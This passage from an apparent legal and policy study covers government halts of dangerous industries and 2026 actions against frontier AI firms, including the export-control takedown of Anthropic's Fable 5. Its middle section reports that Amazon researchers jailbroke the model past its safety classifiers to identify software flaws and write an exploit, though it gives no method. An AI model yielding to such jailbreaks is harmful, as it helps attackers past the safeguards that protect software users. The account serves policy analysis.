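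Salazar announced the same day that he would try again, and on 12 July he issued a second order. The appeals judge Southwick (2013), in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*, called it the same "in scope and substance", but with a fuller explanation and more evidence. The U.S. government's *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010) lists the department's three reasons for the new order: the department needed time to improve safety rules, the industry needed time to work out how to contain a runaway well, and BP's spill was using all the available clean-up equipment. Feldman later held the department in contempt for defying him, but the appeals court disagreed because his injunction had forbidden only the enforcement of the first order.

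The industry's victory therefore lasted twenty days, and the drillers made little use of that time. Six days after the ruling, an official told companies at a meeting that a second moratorium was coming. One executive there took this as a signal not to spend money on restarting.

Salazar lifted the halt on 12 October, seven weeks early. Under the conditions listed in the Interior Department's *Salazar* (2010), each operator's chief executive had to certify that the company complied with the rules, and the company had to show that it could quickly get equipment to contain a blowout. Permits still came slowly, and the department did not approve a well of the kind it had suspended until the end of February 2011. Even shallow-water permits, which the order never covered, fell from about twelve a month to twelve in six months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. lifts moratorium on deep-water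 drilling in Gulf of Mexico* (2010).

Estimates of the cost varied by source. Federal officials thought that operators would spend $1.8 billion less over the six months and that the Gulf Coast would temporarily lose as many as 8,000 to 12,000 jobs. Van Ryan (2010), in *New Study*, a post for the oil industry's main lobbying group, publicised an estimate of more than 19,500 jobs and $5 billion. Aldy, in *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, later found that employment and wages had risen in Louisiana's oil-producing parishes, partly because of clean-up work. Particular companies could still suffer severely. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a study of how governments halt dangerous systems, notes that rigs left the Gulf and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

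### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 to 2020

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the model on 11 March and the European Union on 12 March. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had been vouching for the aircraft's safety, did so on 13 March.

The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) banned American airlines from flying the two models anywhere and everyone else from flying them in US airspace. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. The FAA cited wreckage and satellite data suggesting that two crashes might share a cause, but it did not claim to know what the cause was. The order had no end date, and an airline that disobeyed it could lose its right to operate.

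Boeing said it was still confident in the 737 MAX but recommended the suspension itself, according to AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX*, so airlines had little reason to go to court. But Boeing wanted the suspension to be short, and in December 2019 the FAA's head, Steve Dickson, complained that the company was pursuing an unrealistic schedule. Boeing dismissed its chief executive that month and stopped building the aircraft in January.

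The FAA lifted its ban on 737 MAX flights on 18 November 2020, after twenty months. Its *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) required airlines to fix each existing aircraft before it flew again, carry out maintenance and give pilots new training.

By January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the 737 MAX grounding at $18.6 billion, which Travel Weekly breaks down into $8.3 billion of compensation for airlines, $6.3 billion of extra production costs and $4 billion for suspending production. The company lost $636 million in 2019, after making $10.4 billion the year before. Its shares fell about 11%, or roughly $27 billion, on 11 and 12 March 2019, and rose slightly on the day the FAA grounded the plane. Investors had already reacted to the crash and the foreign bans, so an event study of the American order alone would suggest that it cost them nothing.

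### Gas exports, 2024

On 26 January 2024 the Biden administration stopped approving new licences to export liquefied natural gas to countries without a US free-trade agreement, including Japan and all of the European Union. It wanted to update its studies of how exports affected the climate and American energy prices. Companies that already had licences could keep exporting.

Sixteen Republican-led states sued, and on 1 July Judge James Cain blocked the pause. He called it "completely without reason or logic" and beyond the Energy Department's authority, the West Virginia Record reported. According to S&P Global (2024), his main complaint was that the department had always kept processing applications while it updated its studies, so stopping was a "complete reversal".

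The ruling had little practical effect. It required the department to resume considering applications but could not make it approve them, and the Natural Gas Act sets no deadline for decisions, as Axios' *Biden's LNG limbo ... is now in limbo* (2024) pointed out. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says officials remained cautious about new approvals. In November the government appealed, arguing that the states had gone to the wrong court, according to Good. President Trump ended the pause on his first day in office, 20 January 2025.

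The owners' losses are hard to estimate because the pause affected projects that companies had not yet decided to build. Exporters who already had licences may have gained, since the pause held back their future competitors.

### Germany's nuclear exit, 2011 to 2023

In late 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the operating lives of Germany's 17 nuclear reactors by an average of twelve years. Three months later an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. Within days, officials ordered the seven oldest German reactors to shut down for three months. That summer parliament closed those seven and one other for good and set closing dates for the remaining nine, the latest in 2022. An energy crisis delayed the last three closures until April 2023.

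The hurried three-month order fared worst in court. In 2013, judges ruled that the state of Hesse had unlawfully imposed it on the energy company RWE's Biblis plant, because officials had neither given the company a hearing nor shown the kind of danger the law required.

In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court largely upheld the permanent closure, ruling that parliament could end nuclear power but owed the owners some redress for two kinds of loss. The first was electricity that RWE and the Swedish company Vattenfall no longer had time to produce under the allowances the state had given each reactor in 2002. The second was money that owners had spent on their plants in the few months when they could rely on the extension. The court did not require compensation for the profits they would have made in the twelve extra years.

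Parliament's first attempt at a compensation law failed, and in 2020 the court told it to try again. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay €2.43 billion, of which Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and a subsidiary of E.ON €42.5 million. In return, the companies dropped their lawsuits.

### A law that grants the power, and reasons that hold up

An American president cannot stop a private business just because doing so seems urgent. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

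Courts are more likely to uphold an order to stop an activity when the law clearly authorizes it. Congress has explicitly allowed the FAA to issue immediate orders in an aviation emergency. The Natural Gas Act, by contrast, requires officials to approve exports unless they conflict with the public interest, so it is a poor basis for refusing to consider any export applications. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic importance. Stopping the largest AI companies from training new models would almost certainly be such a power, so a regulator that relied on an old, vaguely worded law would probably lose.

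An agency with the power to stop an activity must also explain why it used that power. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, judges can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". They ask whether officials looked at the relevant evidence, connected it to their decision and considered obvious alternatives. Officials cannot defend a decision with reasons they came up with after being sued. An AI regulator that halted all training above some amount of compute would have to explain why it chose that amount and why it did not stop only the developers whose safeguards had failed.

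In the drilling case, Salazar wrote a better order in less than three weeks, which shows that an agency can recover quickly from this kind of defeat if it has the evidence. The Act does not require Congress to give reasons, so legislators could avoid the problem by writing a pause into law.

### When the government has to pay

A halt can be lawful and still oblige the government to compensate owners. The constitutional rule that protects utilities from prices that are far too low also covers a regulatory taking, which is a rule that reduces the value of property so far that the government has to pay for it. A rule that destroys all economic use of a piece of land nearly always counts. For most other rules, courts weigh three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Company v. New York City* (1978), in which the city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central station build an office tower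 on top of it:

- how much the rule costs the owner, compared with the value of the whole property;
- how far it upsets expectations on which the owner had reasonably invested;
- the character of the government's action, since a seizure is harder to justify than a general rule that protects the public.

The station's owner lost, mainly because it could go on running the station as before.

Suppose Congress barred every developer from starting a large training run for a year. One developer has leased chips for five years at $10 billion a year. It uses some of them to serve customers and rents out others, recovering $7 billion of the first year's cost. The $3 billion it loses is 30% of that year's lease but 6% of the whole lease. Courts generally measure the loss against the larger total. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court rejected landowners' argument that a 32-month ban on building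 was automatically a taking of their property for that period. Even if the chips stood idle all year, the developer would lose 20% of the whole lease, and courts have upheld rules that cut a property's value by three-quarters.

The developer's expectations would not help it much either. Governments have publicly discussed limits on AI since at least 2023, and several leaders of AI companies have asked for a slower pace. The developer would have a better case if the government had licensed the training run or promised to allow it. The character of the action also favours the government, because the law would apply to everyone and aim to prevent harm. That would change if Congress singled out one company, or if officials took the idle chips for their own use.

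A deployment limit would be even harder to challenge. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers, including those that traders had acquired legally, because the owners could still keep them. Similarly, a developer barred from releasing a model would still own it and could use it internally.

The result is less certain for an indefinite ban, especially if it left a company with specialised chips that nobody else wanted. But a government that loses a takings claim can normally keep the ban in place if it pays compensation. AI developers also lack utilities' legal right to a minimum return, so the Constitution gives their investors fairly little protection.

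### Compensation in Europe and under treaties

Germany's Constitutional Court held that closing the country's nuclear reactors was not an expropriation, because the state did not acquire them. But it also held that a rule limiting how owners use their property can be lawful only with compensation if it would otherwise burden them unfairly. An American court would usually ask how much of the property's value was left, whereas the German judges looked closely at what the state had led the owners to rely on. They awarded compensation for wasted investment even though the phase-out as a whole was legitimate. The European Court of Human Rights similarly looks for a fair balance between owners and the public, and it accepts payments below market value when a government has a good enough reason.

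Investment treaties are more generous to investors, but only to foreign ones. They let foreign investors bring claims against a government before a panel of arbitrators, usually without going through the national courts first. The arbitrators decide whether the government has in effect expropriated the investment or treated the investor unfairly, for instance by breaking assurances. Compensation for an expropriation is normally the investment's full market value, including expected profits.

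Vattenfall used this route in 2012, under the Energy Charter Treaty, and claimed €4.7 billion plus interest. Its German competitors had the same grievance but could not use the treaty against their own government. The 2021 agreement gave Vattenfall less than a third of what it had claimed, and the arbitrators never ruled on the case. Companies sometimes lose such cases, as the tobacco company Philip Morris did in 2016 when a tribunal rejected its claim against Uruguay over cigarette packet rules.

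Treaty claims by foreign investors would matter little for an American pause. Most of the owners are American. No agreement lets SoftBank of Japan or MGX of Abu Dhabi, both large investors in OpenAI, bring such a claim against the United States. Singaporean investors can bring one under a trade agreement, and they include GIC, a state fund that has bought Anthropic shares. But the United States had not lost a case of this kind by 2025, and these agreements usually contain exceptions for national security.

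### Why the grounding lasted

The FAA's clear legal basis only partly explains why its order held up better than the drilling and gas pauses, because the drilling law was reasonably clear too.

A visible disaster made it easier to justify stopping an activity. Officials who paused gas exports were worried about gradual harm to the climate, and opponents could easily describe the pause as an election-year gesture. The drilling moratorium did follow a disaster, but it also mattered whether the accident revealed anything about the equipment that had not failed. In Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, the lawyer David Guest argued that the government would ground a whole fleet if one jumbo jet crashed, and should treat rigs the same way. Feldman thought that one failed rig proved little about the others. The FAA had a stronger case for grounding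 the 737 MAX, since those planes shared nearly the same design, whereas the rigs differed and several companies ran them.

AI could resemble either case. If one company's model caused a disaster, its competitors would argue that theirs were different. A regulator would need evidence that the danger came from something the models had in common, such as similar training methods or the same missing safeguard. Collecting that evidence before an accident would make a later order much easier to defend.

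Foreign regulators had also removed the usual objection that a limit sends business to other countries. By the time the FAA acted, at least 42 countries besides the EU's members had grounded the aircraft, and an American exemption would have been of little use to Boeing. In the 2010 drilling case, oil companies warned that rigs would move elsewhere. An American pause on AI would look more like the drilling case unless other countries, above all China, had stopped first.

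Finally, Boeing knew roughly what it had to do to get the aircraft flying again. It had to fix the software, and pilots had to learn the changes. This gave the company a reason to spend money on the repair instead of on litigation. It also made it hard to argue that the order was endless, although it had no end date. The first drilling order had an end date but no condition for lifting it early. The second explained when the department might lift it early, but it lasted until the department chose to end it. An AI regulator might not be able to specify the repair, but it could at least specify the test that a model has to pass and who will run it.

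### What the halts did to owners

| Halt | Did it bind? | How long did it last? | What did the owners lose? | What did the state give in return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater drilling | Yes, even while the injunction was in force | Four and a half months, then slow permits | No reliable figure for shareholders | Nothing |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Yes | 20 months | $18.6 billion in costs by January 2020 | Nothing |
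| Gas-export licences | Only on new licences | Almost a year | Delay to unbuilt projects | Nothing |
| German reactors | Yes | Permanently | Up to €19 billion, by press estimates of the companies' claims | €2.43 billion |

The German exit counts as discipline despite the payment, because the owners received only a small part of what they had sought. The grounding is harder to classify. When it began, passengers were afraid of the aircraft and foreign airports were closed to it, so Boeing's shareholders might have accepted a grounding of a few weeks. The grounding became discipline when the FAA refused to follow Boeing's timetable.

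The gas and drilling cases suggest that delay can be more effective than a formal halt. Judges ordered officials to resume work but could not order them to approve anything. If companies need a permit before they act, a cautious official can stop them by not answering; otherwise, the government has to issue an order and defend it. Developers can currently start a training run in the United States without anyone's permission, so the legal burden would fall on the government. A licensing law would shift that burden to the companies, but it would also let officials stall for bad reasons.

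### How little AI law provides for stopping

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, checked whether any of forty existing AI instruments, including national laws, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own safety policies, contain anything like the FAA's power. For each, Perez asked whether it lets an authority order a halt, obliges a company to carry one out, or requires developers to build in a way of stopping the system. Perez also recorded what the halt would apply to, such as a running system, a service or a decision to develop a model.

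Only seven of the forty contain a binding requirement of any of these kinds. They are the EU's AI Act, two Chinese regulations on AI services, two South Korean laws, Vietnam's AI law and a Californian law on labelling AI content. Even seven is a generous count, because the Californian law makes a developer withdraw a customer's licence if the customer removes the ability to label AI content, but the model keeps running for everyone else.

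Only the EU, Vietnam and South Korea, under the older of its two laws, provide for stopping an AI system while it is running. EU rules require that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it, but they give no public authority the right to do so. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue for refusing. South Korea lets the head of any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because no particular agency is responsible for it. Vietnam's law divides duties most clearly and lets officials require a company to suspend a system after a serious incident.

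The gaps in these instruments are mostly in the practical details that the FAA's order and the later repair rules supplied. None of the instruments covers the servers, chips or electricity that an AI system runs on. None specifies who should check that a system has stopped or what evidence would justify switching it back on. Many leave the company to decide whether its system has become dangerous enough to stop. California and New York require developers to report serious safety incidents, but those laws don't give the officials who receive the reports the power to stop the model.

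Perez also studied reported incidents in which AI had caused harm. In 506 of the 632 cases where a stop was possible but absent, legal authority was missing, not technology. That share depends heavily on the decision to count deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. For physical harm and for AI systems that act on their own, the technical means were more often missing.

The survey excludes laws not written for AI, so it leaves out the export-control power that the US government used against Anthropic in June 2026. Governments may therefore have more power than the seven binding laws in the survey give them, but Congress designed the export-control power for another purpose, and courts may read it narrowly. None of the seven laws targets the decision to train a model. The commitments to delay training that Perez found are all voluntary, and most are in policies that the companies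 wrote and can rewrite.

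## What governments have already imposed on frontier AI firms

In June 2026 the US government used its export-control powers, rather than any AI law, to take two frontier AI models off the market. It then delayed another company's release. It has also spent most of the year trying to exclude Anthropic from military work. These actions are closer to a pause or a deployment limit than any precedent from oil or banking, but officials improvised them, and most of them targeted one company.

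### Three days on sale

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners who defend important software. On 9 June it released two versions of a successor. Mythos 5 went to the partners, while Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, was available to anyone. The safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

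Amazon's researchers then found a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to point out software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on 11 June. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

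The complaint that led to the models going offline came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's top investors (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Amazon, which also supplies and competes with Anthropic, may have worried about its own liability if a customer misused Fable 5. It said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks. The case shows that a large shareholder doesn't necessarily defend a company against the state.

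On the morning of 12 June officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the models. At 1 p.m. they phoned again and gave the company 90 minutes to do so. They cited a national security threat but, according to an Anthropic source, did not explain it. The deadline passed with the models still running. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even a foreign employee of Anthropic in California. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it had shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

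Anthropic let the 90 minutes run out but obeyed the letter the same evening, which suggests that the legal order mattered more than the threat. The worldwide shutdown was also deliberate. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reported that Amodei phoned the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to say that the letter would take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

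### Was the danger real?

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the jailbreak had uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, no frontier developer could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law.

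Anthropic later tested the claim about other models and reported that even Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had shown Amazon's findings to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who agreed that the government had overreacted. But David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

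Mowshowitz took a position between the two in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. He thought there had been no real jailbreak, since the researchers had essentially asked the model to fix some code, but that Anthropic should still have taken Fable 5 down when officials asked. A government that suspects an emergency can't always wait for proof, and a short, mistaken halt does less harm than a missed attack. This argument is stronger for a halt of a few days than for one of eighteen days.

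### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington with changes that it thought had solved the problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, and the National Security Agency judged them inadequate and asked for more. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of attempts. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests from programmers among Anthropic's customers.

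Lutnick lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June he allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes his announcement that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model.

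The government also got lasting promises from Anthropic. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company agreed to let officials test important new models and their safeguards before release, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to set aside computing power for government research. Some of this was not new, since Anthropic had already been cooperating with federal testers for nearly two years.

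The halt seems to have had little financial effect. At October's rate of $81 billion a year, Anthropic's total sales over eighteen days would be about $4 billion. The loss must have been far smaller, because sales were lower in June, the two models had been out for only three days, and every older model stayed available. Fundraising did not visibly suffer either, since Anthropic kept preparing its record listing over the summer. The company was still private in June, so there was no share price from which to estimate how much its investors expected to lose.

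### How export controls reached a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods or technology abroad. Under the department's "deemed export" rule, an American company that shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in Texas is treated as exporting it to China. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter, without consulting the public or publishing anything.

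Officials had often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about sales to China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, identifies the June letter as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered foreigners everywhere. Good reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and did not need to.

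The legal argument depends on whether using a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that it does. Customers send questions and get answers, but they never receive the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. The department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not the same as receiving it. One of the two provisions that officials cited covers military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to people from every country.

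The department could have replied that access may leak some of the technology, because a competitor can train its own model on a large number of Fable 5's answers, a practice known as distillation. It could also have argued, as Rozenshtein suggests, that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it helped somebody build a cyberweapon. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters could not separate those answers from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

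No court settled these questions, partly because Anthropic never sued over the letter. It needed the goodwill of the officials who could restore its models, and a lawsuit might have taken longer than building a new classifier. Congress had also exempted most decisions under the export law from the Administrative Procedure Act, which opponents had used to block the 2010 drilling halt. A challenger would therefore have had to show that officials had exceeded the law or violated the Constitution.

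One customer, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June to have a federal judge in Washington cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The government withdrew the controls a week later, which left the judge little to cancel. The government therefore still has a power that no judge has approved or rejected, and companies have to plan as if the government can use it.

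### Approval without a licence

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier AI that ruled out compulsory licensing. He had planned to sign an earlier draft in May, at a ceremony with technology executives, but cancelled after Sacks and others in the industry phoned him. They worried that a voluntary review might turn into a licensing requirement, according to Lawfare. The version he signed invites developers to show the government new frontier models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in the draft. Just Security argued that he could not have made the review compulsory without a new or existing law that allowed it.

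The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the order is mostly about cybersecurity. The order assigns the work to the Treasury, with the defence and homeland security departments, and moves away from earlier policy's concern with whether models behave as people intend. A company could therefore satisfy it with a model that resists hackers but is unsafe in other ways.

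The arrangement was voluntary, but it soon delayed an OpenAI launch. OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 available to everyone on 26 June, but the government asked it to begin with a small group of partners whose names officials had seen. Altman called this "bad news" and complied. The administration approved a general release on 8 July, and OpenAI launched the model the next day, thirteen days late. OpenAI had not received a letter like Anthropic's. Perez traces the government's formal leverage to testing agreements that OpenAI had signed voluntarily, but OpenAI had also just seen what happened to Anthropic.

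Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the White House now in effect licenses frontier models by deciding what standards they must meet, who sees them first and when the public gets them. The administration finished its "voluntary framework" in early August but did not publish it. By October outsiders still did not know which models it covered or whether companies could share models with other governments, as Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out in Lawfare. The Information reported in November that officials were refusing to release the framework.

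Such a system differs from a real licence in ways that matter to investors. An electricity company refused a new power station gets written reasons and can appeal, but OpenAI had no refusal to appeal against, and its investors had no published rules to help them estimate the cost. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry had begun to miss President Biden's approach, which many of them had opposed.

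According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework also leaves out open models, including the leading Chinese ones, which anybody can download. American developers can therefore complain that the government delays only them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* adds that each sudden intervention makes Chinese open models more attractive to foreign customers, because Washington cannot switch them off.

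### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The longest fight of the year began when Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February and 3 March Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told every federal agency to stop using its products. They also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the first announcement.

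The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Anthropic filed the narrower case, which concerned a procurement law, directly in the federal appeals court in Washington (*Brief of Petitioner*, 2026). In April that court declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's choice of AI suppliers in wartime.

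In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures early in the case and ruled them illegal on 27 August. She called the government's supporting record "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026) and concluded that officials wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising them (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Four weeks later the Washington court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on the other designation (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the ruling still stood in mid-November (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

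The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the judges addressed different questions. Lin asked whether the government had punished a company for its opinions. The appeals judges accepted that a supplier able to alter its models is a security concern, regardless of what started the dispute. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the Pentagon on similar grounds, arguing that the military cannot base its plans on a supplier that keeps a say over lawful uses.

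Anthropic told the appeals court that the designation would affect its revenue and its investors (So, 2026, *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*). EFF, a digital rights group that supported the company in court, estimated that the full sanctions would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. That is only around 1% of a year's sales at October's rate.

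In this dispute the government was trying to remove a limit on AI rather than impose one. If Anthropic's shareholders considered only profit, they may well have wanted the same thing as the Pentagon. The government could exclude Anthropic from some military work, but it could not make the managers drop the company's two restrictions.

### The consumer-protection inquiry

In October the FTC, which enforces consumer-protection and antitrust law, confirmed it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said it had made similar demands of people at other AI companies, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*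 (2026).

The FTC can do more than subpoena information from a company. It usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, but it can obtain an order, which typically lasts 20 years, and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking a 2012 order. The penalty was about 9% of its 2018 revenue, and its shares rose on the day the news came out.

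The FTC has also made companies destroy models. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete the facial recognition models the company had built from users' pictures without proper consent. Nobody has tried this on a frontier model. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

### What the written laws allow

Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws aimed specifically at frontier developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises the California and New York laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law, which the state adopted in July.

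| Law | Takes effect | Main duties of large developers | Can officials stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Pay for an independent audit every year from 2028 | No |
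| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Document the model; for the most capable, assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents | Yes |

New York's law was stronger when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version barred the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of serious harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it six months later, only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. This fits well with Pepper Culpepper's theory that business does best when few voters are watching, since the public saw a safety law pass while the companies got most of what they wanted in the details.

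The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. It can first negotiate with the developer and accept binding promises instead. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules. The Commission appears not to have fined a developer or ordered a model's withdrawal in the first four months of enforcement.

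The European Commission may well move slowly. It opened a case against the social network X under a different law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, in December 2025. X belonged to xAI by then, so the fine fell on a frontier AI firm's group. Later that month the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country. An EU order to withdraw an American model would probably face similar pressure from Washington, as well as any from investors.

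Italy acted much faster with an older law. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after adding an age check and a way for people to keep their conversations out of training. As with Fable 5, officials used a law that had little to do with AI safety, and the company changed its product to get back on the market.

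### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

**fine × chance of having to pay it > gain from breaking the rule**

Suppose a developer expects to make an extra $500 million by releasing a model before finishing its safety tests, and thinks it has a one-in-five chance of being punished. The fine would have to exceed $2.5 billion to deter the early release.

American state fines are far smaller than that. At October's rate, Anthropic sold about $154,000 of services a minute, so New York's $1 million fine for a first violation equals six and a half minutes of sales, and its $3 million fine for repeat violations equals less than twenty minutes. California's maximum is also $1 million per violation. A prosecutor could count many violations, but would need 2,500 to reach $2.5 billion.

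The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. On revenue of $81 billion, the maximum is $2.43 billion, or about eleven days of sales, which falls just short of deterring the developer in the example. The Commission also has to use revenue from the previous financial year. Anthropic sold only $4.6 billion in 2025, so a decision in 2026 could fine it at most about $138 million, or 15 hours of sales at October's rate. The cap will rise steeply in 2027, but it will lag behind current sales for as long as the company grows this fast.

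Alphabet's revenue was about $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising. If the Commission counted the whole group's revenue, the cap on a fine would be around $12 billion, however little the Gemini model in question had earned. The EU law therefore deters Google far more than a company that sells only models.

A halt deters differently from a fine because it takes away the gain itself. If a regulator stopped all of Anthropic's sales, the lost revenue would exceed the EU's maximum fine on the eleventh day. Investors seem to recognize the difference. Alibaba's shares, for example, rose on the news of its fine.

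Besides any fine, a violation on the public record helps anyone who later sues over an injury, and it may deter cautious customers such as banks. The publication rules may also constrain companies more than the penalties alone would, because breaking a published safety framework can amount to deceiving customers, which the FTC can pursue under laws that predate frontier AI.

### Overriding investors, or punishing a critic?

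One reading of 2026 is that the American government can already do what it likes with frontier AI firms. It took the most capable public model offline in an afternoon, kept it offline for eighteen days, and delayed another company's release just by asking. The day after the takedown, a person familiar with the matter told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House." Shareholders had no veto, and there is no sign that any of them tried to block either action.

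The other reading is that officials used a vague power against a company they disliked. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that one official said everybody had called Anthropic a bad actor, and that a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested the problem might need only an "attitude fix". Anthropic said it had received explicit approval to release Fable 5. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, criticised the use of a tool designed for foreign adversaries against a company already in court with the same administration. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, it was hard to tell a safety measure from an attempt to crush the company. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation in the Pentagon case makes that suspicion reasonable.

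There is some evidence against the second reading. Officials said their concern applied to any model as capable as Mythos, and two weeks later they held back GPT-5.6, although OpenAI was on good terms with the Pentagon. Bessent, who took Amazon's call, had previously helped repair relations with Anthropic. The testers rejected Anthropic's first fixes but accepted later ones, which would be odd if the government were pursuing a vendetta. Officials also had a separate grievance, because Anthropic had given access to Mythos to a foreign company that the White House said had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic's side said it had withdrawn the access without being threatened.

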